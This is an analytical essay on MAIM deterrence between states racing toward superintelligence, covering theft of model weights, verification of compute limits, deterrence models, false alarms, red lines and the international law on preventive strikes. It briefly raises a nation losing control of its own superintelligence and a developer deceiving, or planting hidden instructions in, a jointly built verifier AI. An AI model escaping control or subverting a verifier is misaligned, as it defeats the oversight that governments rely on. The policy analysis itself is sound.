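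Wildeford and Delaney question whether any country will get far enough ahead to make strikes necessary. In 2025 they put China about six months behind the United States, and they described progress since 2022 as gradual enough for others to absorb. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state could turn a gap of that size into a much larger one by starting an intelligence recursion. They note that most frontier AI companies are planning for one, and they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help make smarter AI.

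A calculation shows how the same six months could mean very different things. Suppose that the length of task that country A's AIs can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as in AISI's estimate for hacking. With a six-month lead, A's systems can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as country B's:

2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4

Now suppose that A starts a recursion that makes its progress ten times as fast, so that each doubling takes 0.47 months. Six months later, B reaches the point where A began. By then the length of A's tasks has grown about 7,000-fold:

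2^(6/0.47) ≈ 7,000

The 7,000 should not be taken literally, because success at longer hacking tasks is not the same as military power, and a shortage of chips would probably slow A well before then. But the calculation shows why the small gap of recent years does not settle the dispute. That gap arose while human researchers set the pace, so it is weak evidence about what happens when they no longer do.

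Stokes and *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, also partly address different questions. Stokes asks what a country could do with AI that matches people, while the paper warns about what would come soon afterwards. Someone can agree with Stokes that the first AGI would change little in its first month and still worry about its successors a year later.

*Against racing to AGI* gives a different reason to doubt that a recursion would give the leader a decisive advantage. The leader would have to stay in control of its own AI, and very fast development makes it more likely that nobody will control it. If so, the leader has less to gain from racing than it seems. But this does little to show that strikes are unnecessary, since a rival that expects the leader to lose control of a superintelligence still has a reason to stop the project.

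### Copying and stealing the technology

A state that is behind can often catch up more easily than the leader can pull ahead. It can read published research, avoid the leader's failed experiments, and use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. *Against racing to AGI* cites an argument that adding more chips and data now brings smaller gains, which would make it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. Delaney thinks China may count on these advantages to keep it close behind America, and so see no need to attack.

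Recent tests are fairly encouraging for followers. AISI tested the hacking ability of open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese companies. The open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier and cost far less to run, according to The Decoder. In 2025, AISI had put the gap at six to ten months. Wildeford and Delaney's six-month estimate covered AI development as a whole, not just hacking.

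These figures may make followers look closer than they are. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. These tests also compare models that outsiders can use, while developers often have better models that they have not released. This matters most during recursive self-improvement, because a company could keep the AIs that design their successors internal, and rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query.

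A state that falls behind could still try to steal the leader's model weights. Security specialists often rate AI companies on a five-level scale, and only a company at the top level could keep out a capable state that made theft a priority. *Against racing to AGI* places most companies at level two or three and says a few months of quick fixes are unlikely to raise them to level four or five. The CNAS study's recommendation that Washington prepare to steal or reverse engineer a Chinese AGI therefore looks realistic, at least if Chinese companies are no better protected than American ones.

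Return to the example in which A's recursion doubles the length of its AIs' tasks every 0.47 months. If B steals A's model and needs a month to get it running, A's newest systems can handle tasks about four times as long as B's copy can, not thousands of times:

2^(1/0.47) ≈ 4.4

B would then have to decide whether to run its own recursion with the stolen model or keep stealing newer ones. Stealing would get harder each time A discovered a theft. B would also need chips. Delaney notes that China's smaller supply of computing power might keep it from competing with the United States even if both had the same models. If A had ten times as many chips, it could run ten times as many copies of the model and use them to pull ahead again.

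A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that stealing a model is arguably a maiming attack itself, because it narrows the gap in capability. On that view, theft achieves the purpose of a missile strike without destroying anything. The argument has some merit if the fear is domination by another country. But theft makes things worse if the fear is that nobody can control a superintelligence, because two governments would then have the dangerous system and the second would be in a hurry to use it.

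### Limits that both sides can check

An agreement not to attempt a recursion would address both fears, because neither state would build the system that might dominate or escape. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show why such an agreement is difficult even if both states would prefer it. The numbers are what one state gains, depending on what it and its rival do:

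| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 4 | 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state gains more by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 each instead of the 3 they would get if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this misrepresents the race to AGI because it ignores the dangers of rushing and assumes that the winner gets a decisive advantage. In their revised version, a state gets 3 for racing alone and 1 for racing against a rival that also races.

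With the new numbers, a state gains nothing by racing while its rival holds back. If the rival races, however, the state gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back, so even a small suspicion that the rival is cheating makes racing the better choice. The authors warn against reading much into the exact figures, but this result depends only on their order, including the tie between racing alone and holding back together. If racing alone were even slightly worse, a state could tolerate some doubt. Delaney comes to a similar view without the game, arguing that both sides are under pressure to break the agreement first unless each is confident that the other is complying.

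China may be racing to AGI less than American debate assumes. *Against racing to AGI* cites a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found no official rhetoric or spending patterns showing that China is racing to AGI. Stokes's more recent study finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley. A limit on AGI development should be easier for Beijing to accept while China is not trying hard to build AGI, but it will become harder to accept if AGI keeps rising among Beijing's priorities.

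Inspectors could start with what is hard to hide, by counting the chips in a datacenter, reading its electricity meters and comparing both with sales records. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because the evidence is in code and data that the owner wants to keep secret. Neither an American nor a Chinese company would let the other country's officials read its training software.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that AI could help with these inspections. The two governments might jointly build a verifier model and run it on a sealed computer inside the datacenter. It could read everything there but report only whether the project was within the agreed limits. Nuclear arms control has a precedent. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment that measured plutonium inside a closed container and showed inspectors only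 a red or green light, though the equipment never went into regular use.

A verifier would not have to check every record. Suppose that a developer falsifies 1% of its training records, and the verifier picks 300 at random and repeats the computing to see if it gets the same result. The chance of missing every false record is only about 5%:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The AI would have to judge whether people were really directing the research, which would be harder than the plutonium detector's task. A developer might try to deceive the AI, and each government would need to be sure that the other had not given it hidden instructions. The AI also could not check undeclared datacenters.

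Location checks on chips could help find undeclared datacenters. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by cable. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. If a chip that should be in Malaysia keeps taking too long to answer a server in Singapore, inspectors know something is wrong.

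The method works only if nobody can copy the secret key that identifies each chip. It can't show what a chip is computing or detect chips that were never part of the system. China is building up its own chip industry, so an agreement would have to cover Chinese factories as well as Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips.

Some proposals go further and would let governments switch chips off. Every chip in a large datacenter might need a new permit each week, signed by both the American and Chinese governments, to keep working. If inspectors found a violation, either government could refuse to sign, and the project would end within a week without a strike. But either government could also refuse for other reasons. China could shut down American datacenters during a dispute over Taiwan, or a hacker could shut them down for a ransom. The governments could reduce this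 risk by putting the switch only on chips used for the largest training runs, but they would then need to keep those runs from moving to other chips.

These tools are at different stages. Governments could send inspectors and read electricity meters now, if the owners agreed. Location checks are close to practical use. Late in 2025, Nvidia was preparing optional software that estimates where a chip is from how long messages take to travel. But optional software will not stop a government that owns the building and has engineers to take the chips apart. An agreement between great powers would need chips that resist such tampering, and most chips already in datacenters were not built to do so. There is no public sign that rival governments have tried a shared AI verifier or a joint off-switch on a frontier project. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja called the picture of how verification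 might work "early yet promising". A treaty signed in 2026 would have to rely mainly on human inspectors, satellites and spies.

Even good verification only reveals a violation, and something has to happen afterwards. The original version of the game shows how much depends on this. A state that cheats gets 4 if nobody notices and would have had 3 by complying. Let *d* be the chance that the other side catches it in time. If the other side responds just by racing as well, the cheater gets 2 when caught, so cheating is worth

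4 × (1 − *d*) + 2 × *d* = 4 − 2*d*

This is less than 3 only when *d* is above one half. If the other side can also disable the project, leaving the cheater with 1, cheating is worth 4 − 3*d*, and any chance of being caught above one in three is enough to deter it. If nothing happens to a state that breaks the agreement, it always does better by cheating.

A threat of force lets an agreement work with weaker inspections, but if inspections are good, milder penalties might be enough in principle. These could be sanctions, the loss of access to chips, or the knowledge that the other side will start racing again. However, it is hard to catch a cheater in time. A state that discovers a rival's recursion after three months cannot undo the damage by starting its own, and sanctions take longer than three months to hurt. In that case, the only useful response is to stop the project directly.

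Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to back up any agreement, and Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium depends on a willingness to bomb datacenters outside it. If every large cluster had an off-switch under joint control, governments would rarely need sabotage or bombing. But a state that planned to cheat would probably build its secret datacenter with chips that had no switch.

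## Would the threat of sabotage deter a state from racing?

A threat of sabotage deters leaders only if they expect to do better by holding back than by racing. David Abecassis of MIRI divides this into seven conditions. The state must be unable to reach superintelligence without crossing its rivals' red line, and both sides must know where that line is. The rivals must notice when the state crosses it, and they must have both the means and the will to carry out their threat. The state must also expect to lose more than it could gain by crossing, and its leaders must respond to costs and benefits. Abecassis concludes that MAIM, as proposed, is unlikely to be effective or stable. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to him and several other critics in September 2025.

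### What a racing state stands to lose

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argue that even a believable threat might not deter a state. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they write that halting an AI project has "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack, because the state loses the project either way. The government might as well go ahead with the project, since the saboteurs could fail.

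A simple model shows how much this objection depends on the saboteurs' chances. Suppose that a government values superintelligence at *V* and would build it with probability *q* if nobody interfered. The attempt costs *c*. Rivals stop it with probability *p*, and may add a further punishment that costs the government *k*. If the government gets nothing by holding back, racing pays when

(1 − *p*)*qV* − *c* − *pk* > 0

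Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100, and its project costs 5 and has an even chance of success if rivals don't stop it. If rivals impose no further punishment, racing is worthwhile unless they are more than 90% likely to stop the project, because the government risks only 5 for an even chance of winning 100. If they would also impose a punishment worth 50 when they stop the project, any chance of being stopped above 45% is enough to deter the government. These values are only illustrative, since nobody knows how a real government would value superintelligence. But if a government can lose only the project, sabotage has to be extremely reliable to deter it.

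Abecassis makes the same point without algebra. He thinks MAIM could probably outweigh a prize this large only if it included attacks on assets unrelated to AI. That would turn it from deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which strategists often consider less stable.

The calculation also assumes that a government is safe if it holds back. If it expects a rival to race, it has to count what it would lose if that rival won. Call this expected loss *R*. A government that wins the race itself avoids the loss, so in effect it is racing for *V* + *R*:

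(1 − *p*)*q*(*V* + *R*) − *c* − *pk* > 0

With *R* at 40, rivals need a 93% chance of stopping the project to deter the government from racing, or 54% if they would also punish it. *R* depends partly on whether the government could sabotage its rival in turn, because waiting is less risky for a state with good hackers and missiles than for a state with neither.

Coming second might also be less bad than this. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects risk. Only one develops AGI first, but the other also benefits as the technology spreads. Such a benefit would make *R* negative in the deterrence model. A government that expected to gain 20 from its rival's AGI would hold back if it faced a 39% chance of being caught and punished. Abraham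 and colleagues find that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though both countries may still accelerate.

Fear of losing control of a superintelligence could deter a government even without sabotage. Suppose its leaders think that one successful project in five would end that way, and count the result as a loss of 300. The prize then falls from 100 to 20:

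0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20

With *R* at zero again, a 50% chance of being stopped is now enough to deter them, without any further punishment.

This effect disappears if leaders believe that somebody else will build the superintelligence anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike pays only if the prize exceeds

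*V\** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Here π is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* a fixed cost. If *I* is 5, *D* is 1,000 and π is 0.1, the prize would have to exceed 9,050. A more destructive war raises the threshold further, which is why nuclear weapons deter. In the paper's model of the AGI race, *D* drops out because waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, so even an enormous *D* gives nobody a reason to wait.

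MAIM's proponents could accept this result and use it as an argument for sabotage. If each state can stop the other's project, a state that holds back can also prevent the catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe matters again.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to RAND that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Because rivals would direct their threats at the most dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, the state would have a reason to choose safer ones. It would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it kept fortifying the project despite warnings, rivals would be surer of its intentions and could more easily justify harsher measures. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state that foresaw all this would still race whatever the consequences.

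Their point about methods is the best of these answers because it means a state gives up less by complying. A government that avoids a recursion can still develop AI with human researchers in charge, and profit from it. Suppose this is worth 20 and nobody attacks it. Racing now has to be worth more than 20, so in the original example a 50% chance of being stopped is enough to deter the government, down from 90%. This assumes that the government would also lose its permitted work in an attack, as it might if a shared datacenter were bombed. RAND's comparison between halting and being attacked is accurate only if the red line prohibits nearly all advanced AI.

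The argument about spending is weaker. Suppose that rivals have a 90% chance of stopping the project, and that fortifying it would cut this to 50%. The attempt would then have an expected value of 25 before costs, so the government could spend almost five times its original budget and still expect a net gain. Fortification would slow the project, but it might also turn a barely worthwhile project into a clearly worthwhile one.

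### When sabotage only delays a project

A strike would probably only delay a large project, and *Against racing to AGI* likewise expects deterrence to slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently. This differs from the assumption so far that a project is worth nothing once rivals stop it.

Let *s* be the share of the project's value that survives an attack. Racing pays when

(1 − *p*)*qV* + *psqV* − *c* − *pk* > 0

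If half the value survives and there is no further punishment, racing is worthwhile even when rivals are certain to attack, because the project is still worth 25 and costs 5. In this example, sabotage alone can deter racing only if it destroys at least 90% of the value. If half the value survives but the punishment of 50 is added, rivals need a 60% chance of success to deter racing, up from 45%.

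Abecassis has some evidence that sabotage would delay a rival's AI project but not stop it. In two tabletop exercises about advanced AI, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects slowed down but kept going. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits the sample is limited. The outcome of such a game also depends on how effective its designers and referees think sabotage would be.

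However, a delay might still destroy much of the benefit of racing, because that benefit comes from having a large lead. If a state is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by nine months, it loses the lead and perhaps most of the benefit, even if its model weights are intact. So a rival that is close behind can deter with fairly modest attacks. Russia could not, because it would still be far behind after a nine-month delay. It would have to stop the leading project for years or attack it repeatedly.

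Leaders may also be more cautious than the formula implies. Abecassis notes that states often avoid risks even when the expected gain is positive, and that the near-certain loss of a huge investment might deter them. But he thinks leaders who believe their country's survival is at stake could accept risks they would normally refuse. In the United States, private companies also make many of the key decisions. A company would bear the loss of its datacenter, but much of the punishment *k* would fall on the rest of the country. The government would have to restrain the company, and might hesitate if it feared losing the race as a result.

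### Seeing a race in time

A rival has to notice a recursion in time to sabotage it, so *p* is the chance that it does multiplied by the chance that its attack then works. If it notices in time 90% of the time and 70% of its attacks work, *p* is 0.63. Raising *p* to 0.9 would require, for example, that both chances be about 95%.

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could observe each other this well. His article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Spies and satellites can follow chips, computing power and datacenters, but Arnold argues that these are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as another datacenter. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American policymakers said it had surprised them. DeepSeek had used far less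 computing infrastructure than American companies used for comparable models.

A breakthrough could also come faster than an intelligence service can confirm it, and the service would have many places to look. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, some with several sites. Even good spying has a drawback, because the secrets that show how close a rival is to superintelligence could also help the spy's own country get there first. A state that fears sabotage might spread false information to seem further behind than it is.

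Rendall and colleagues add that governments cannot count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Measurements of what models can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead.

Such errors matter more when real danger is rare. Suppose that in any given quarter there is a 5% chance that a rival is running a recursion. An intelligence service raises the alarm in 90% of the quarters when there is one and in 10% of the quarters when there is not. In 1,000 such quarters, the results would be:

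| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Recursion under way | 45 | 5 |
| No recursion | 95 | 855 |

Of the 140 alarms, only 45 are correct, or about a third. A service that is right 90% of the time in each situation would still be wrong about most of its alarms. If the rival never started a recursion, there would still be a 72% chance of at least one false alarm within three years:

1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72

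The government could wait for a second source to confirm the alarm. If the sources were equally good and their errors were independent, an alarm from both would be right 81% of the time. But requiring both would miss 19% of real recursions, compared with 10% for one source. Sources are also rarely independent in practice, since an analyst who has seen one worrying report will read the next one differently.

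Arnold gives an example of a false alarm: China stockpiles chips for a nationwide cloud service, and Washington mistakes this for a sprint to superintelligence. Washington could also make the opposite mistake and miss a new model design until China had an unbeatable lead. He fears that each government would know how the other might reason and conclude that it should attack first.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state has less reason to hold back if it may be attacked anyway. In the example with a punishment of 50, if a state that holds back still has a 30% chance of being punished by mistake, holding back is worth −15. Rivals then need a 60% chance of stopping a racing state to deter it, up from 45%.

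Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They see inspections, clearer red lines and an agreed escalation ladder as ways to reduce that danger. They are right that spies would misread AI projects even without MAIM. But a government that has prepared an attack, and told its rival that it is ready, can act on a false alarm much faster than one that has not. Mazarr and his colleagues at RAND warned that the two sides would watch each other with near paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

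Inspections would help, but Abecassis argues that MAIM's way of getting them is circular. A state would use the threat of maiming as leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections it would not know when to make the threat. To get around this, it might have to threaten things unrelated to AI until the rival let inspectors in. Governments usually resist such blackmail, and inspections obtained this way would need careful checks before anyone could trust them.

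Even good monitoring might not stay good enough as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. The follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. That source shrinks as the follower closes the gap, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. After two years, a secret project could catch up in 5.74 months, which leaves less time to detect it.

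The leader therefore has less and less time to discover a secret project and respond. It can compensate by monitoring more closely, but that costs money. In Gan's example, the pause lasts 18.9 months. After that, the leader has less than 6.89 months to discover a project and respond, and the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan compares this with a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a five-year pause beginning in 2035.

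The figures come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan assumes that a country responds to cheating by restarting its own AI development. A government willing to use sabotage would only have to interrupt the secret project before it finished, which might take less time than winning the race. But the cheater's computing power would still be growing, so the saboteur too would have less time to act with every year of the pause.

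### Where to draw the line

Abecassis objects that the proposed red line, an intelligence recursion, may come too late, because an AI capable of a recursion might develop a decisive weapon before anyone could identify the recursion and respond. A state could also use what strategists call salami slicing, approaching the line in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war.

He considers moving the line back to the abilities that make a recursion possible, but this also has problems. AI models tend to improve at many things at once, so a company that builds a better programming assistant has probably also built a better AI researcher. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they keep making finished models more capable by training them further or giving them better tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

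Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals plenty of time. If it were faster, governments could use the inspections they had set up to agree on earlier red lines.

They also defend leaving the line imprecise. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew there would be no response.

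These examples show that a state can be vague about its response. They are less helpful when it is unclear whether anything has happened at all. A blackout is obvious and radar can track an aircraft, but a company could hand the last stage of its research to AIs without anyone outside noticing. The American and NATO threats leave open how much damage or provocation is too much, whereas a government enforcing MAIM would also be unsure what its rival had done.

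Recent experience gives some support to both positions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AIs were doing a gradually rising share of their research. This is evidence against recursive self-improvement arriving without warning, since rivals can see the trend in such reports. But a gradual rise is also consistent with salami slicing, in which a state advances in steps too small to provoke an attack. The companies also decide what to measure and publish, and could stop publishing when the figures mattered most.

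A rising share can also be a misleading guide to speed. Suppose that AIs do a share *a* of the steps in a research project, 100 times as fast as people, and that each step has to wait for the one before. The project as a whole then moves faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/100)

| Share of steps that AIs do | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
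| 100% | 100 times |

Most of the acceleration comes when the last slow human steps disappear. A rival that set its red line at 50% automation would threaten a company that was working only twice as fast as before. If it waited for full automation, the remaining work might take only days. A line at around 90% looks more sensible, but outsiders would struggle to tell 90% from 99%. Real projects can do some steps in parallel, and a shortage of chips would limit the final speeds, so the jump may be smaller than in the table.

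Abecassis would move the line much further back, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacenters. Governments can observe both more easily and would have years to react. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. It would also greatly weaken Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to RAND, which depends on a state keeping valuable AI work when it complies. A ban on large clusters would take much of that work away. In the earlier example, losing it would raise the chance needed to deter from 50% back to 90%. Moving the line further from superintelligence makes it easier to monitor but gives states more reason to cross it.

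### Whether leaders would act

A government could have good intelligence and a clear red line and still do nothing. Wildeford and Delaney point out that training an AI model is a normal thing for a company to do, while firing missiles at a datacenter is almost unthinkable. For MAIM to work, leaders would have to see very large training runs as something close to an act of war, and be confident enough in a theory about superintelligence to risk war over it.

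Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes. They say mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject RAND's description of MAIM as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that a bid for total dominance is an act of aggression and that threatening to stop it is self-defence.

The nuclear comparison leaves out what persuaded governments that nuclear weapons had transformed war. They had seen what two bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. There may be no similar demonstration of superintelligence until one state already has it. An earlier scare, such as a serious cyberattack by an AI, might persuade leaders that AI is dangerous without convincing them that a rival's project threatens their country's survival.

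China's leaders might be particularly hard to convince. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Spies could tell China's leaders what American companies were doing, but not whether it would lead to superintelligence. A commenter on his essay adds that Chinese technology executives could always reassure the leadership that they were only slightly behind. The Politburo might prefer hearing that to being advised to attack the United States.

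The threat could also be undermined by doubts that an attacker could carry it out or would be willing to. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit that many if a few sites held most of the chips, but the number would grow as developers spread out their work. Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not be sure that a long-range Chinese missile was carrying a conventional warhead. Chinese leaders who worried that a conventional missile would be mistaken for a nuclear one would be less willing to launch it, and American leaders would know that.

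Timing could also weaken deterrence. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack. Its rivals would therefore have to act before they were certain. If a racing state believed they would keep waiting for better evidence, it might speed up.

The United States could also try to deter the saboteurs. Wildeford and Delaney describe a policy in which Washington promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, fortifies them, and makes their progress hard for outsiders to see. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. If China believed the promise, its threat of sabotage would be much less of a deterrent. Washington might also dismiss a Chinese warning as a bluff because, as Delaney observes, Beijing has issued many "final warnings" and done little to follow through.

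Escalating gradually could make the threat more convincing. Delaney thinks China could show it was serious by starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. But if the American government kept racing after several cyberattacks, it might instead conclude that China was unwilling to do more.

### Delaney's estimate of the whole argument

The three estimates behind Delaney's figure of about 25% for descriptive MAIM also give the chance of each way the argument could fail:

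| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not attack or causes too little delay | 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% |
| China's attacks cause the delay, and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 17% |
| China's attacks cause the delay, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25% |

On these figures, MAIM fails in more than half of cases because China does too little. There is also a 17% chance that China does serious damage and the United States carries on, which could lead to war. That outcome is about two-thirds as likely as success.

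In the successful cases, China has already attacked, and the United States gives up a race it had begun. MAIM's proponents hope for a stronger result, in which leaders foresee the sabotage and never start. Delaney recognises that if Washington were confident that China would attack and that the United States would then back down, its best policy might be not to race, or at least not visibly. An American president who had decided never to back down would not have this reason to hold off.

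Delaney argues that Washington might concede, because American voters have not made AI dominance a priority but would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. The United States could also achieve most of its aims in a world where China remained a great power. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, it would probably provoke retaliation, but if it offered to slow down as well, American leaders could present the result as a safety agreement. A concession could still fail politically, because hawks in Washington might call any settlement a surrender to blackmail.

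One of Delaney's readers finds the argument more plausible, at least for quiet sabotage. He puts the chance that China will fear American AI enough to sabotage it at 90%, that it will then use the milder measures at 95%, and that the United States will give way at 70%, which makes the chance of all three about 60%. But he thinks there is only about a 20% chance that China would go as far as direct strikes. He expects years of persistent hacking that delays superintelligence somewhat, followed by a secret sprint once one side's defences are good enough or training takes few enough resources to hide.

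If he is right, MAIM would be more like an ongoing intelligence contest than a standoff that keeps anyone from racing. Each side would get used to the other's sabotage, and neither would have to decide whether to go to war over it.

### Reassurance as well as threats

A government might also hold back because it is less afraid of what will happen if its rival wins. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not threaten its adversaries' existence even if its AI let it overpower them. This reassurance might only need to make an adversary confident enough not to start a preventive war.

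In the deterrence model, reassurance lowers *R*. If China's expected loss from an American victory fell from 40 to 10, the United States would need a 48% chance of stopping and punishing a Chinese project to deter China, down from 54%. The change is modest because China would still want the benefits of winning. Reassurance has a larger effect on the decision to attack, since a government that expects to survive its rival's superintelligence has much less reason to bomb a datacenter.

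Such a promise is hard to make believable. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AIs not to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. China would need a way to verify these instructions, and American leaders might refuse such strict limits.

Mazarr would go further and have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. His proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, also includes better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, including dispersing and protecting datacenters. It relies on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither country faces a single moment when it must strike or lose. He accepts that leaders might be tempted to attack if a sharp threshold did appear, and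 that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

Mazarr's strategy is partly compatible with MAIM, which also calls for more communication and transparency. But a government cannot promise never to attack a rival's AI project while relying on the threat of an attack. The protected datacenters he proposes are also the kind of hardening that MAIM's proponents treat as a warning sign. If the United States adopted his strategy while China was still thinking in terms of MAIM, China could see the new defences as preparation for an intelligence recursion.

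## Would a strike be lawful?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids every member state to threaten or use force against another, which is already something like the promise Mazarr wants from the United States and China. A missile strike on a datacenter would break this rule unless one of the Charter's two exceptions applied. The first is force authorised by the Security Council, but the United States, China and Russia could each veto a resolution against their own AI projects. The second is self-defence, which Article 51 permits "if an armed attack occurs".

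These articles belong to the law on the resort to force, which determines whether a state may attack. The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, determines what a state may attack and how. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that this law binds aggressor and victim equally. A government can therefore commit a war crime while acting in self-defence, and an aggressor can choose a lawful target.

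### Self-defence against a future threat

In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Britain pleaded self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many governments and lawyers still use this standard and accept that a state may strike first if an attack on it is about to begin. Others read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and think the attack must already have started.

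Most lawyers in both camps reject preventive self-defence, which is the use of force against a threat that may grow later. The UN Charter's text doesn't support it, and any state that feared a neighbour's rise could claim a right to attack based on a forecast. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General concluded that a state with a good case for preventive action should bring that case to the Council.

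Governments do not always follow this advice. After bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the United States told the UN Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell calls the attacks aggression. France, Germany and the United Kingdom issued a supportive statement, but critics saw it as political support for the aim, not a legal defence of the bombing.

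Suppose country B believes that country A will have superintelligence in four months. B has no case under Webster's standard, since it has months to deliberate and could still negotiate. B is also predicting that A will gain a capability, not that A will attack. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in 1986 that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules the state has accepted. If building weapons is not an armed attack, training an AI model can hardly be one.

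B's lawyers might argue that imminence should depend on whether B will have a later chance to defend itself. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts accepted a version of this "last window of opportunity" argument. The argument suits superintelligence unusually well, because A might disarm B before B could respond. But the experts' version requires an adversary that has clearly committed itself to attacking, while the case for MAIM depends only on what A could do, whatever A intends. B would also need good evidence, which an intelligence service could not supply if only a third of its alarms were right, as in the earlier example.

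Self-defence is an even worse fit if B fears that A will lose control of its AI, because A would not be planning to attack anyone. B might instead plead necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation when it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the ICJ accepted that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. This test covers more distant threats than Webster's but requires a very high degree of certainty. Necessity also cannot excuse aggression under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission published in 2001, so it might excuse some covert sabotage but not a missile strike.

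### Is a bid for dominance aggression?

Rehman and his RAND colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a bid for dominance "can be considered an act of war" and that sabotage can be a proportionate response.

Current law supports Rehman's position. The UN Charter has no category called "act of war", and the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression requires armed force. Its examples include invasion, bombardment and blockade, but nothing like research. A state that secretly built a superintelligence to rule the world would not commit aggression under this definition until it used or sponsored force.

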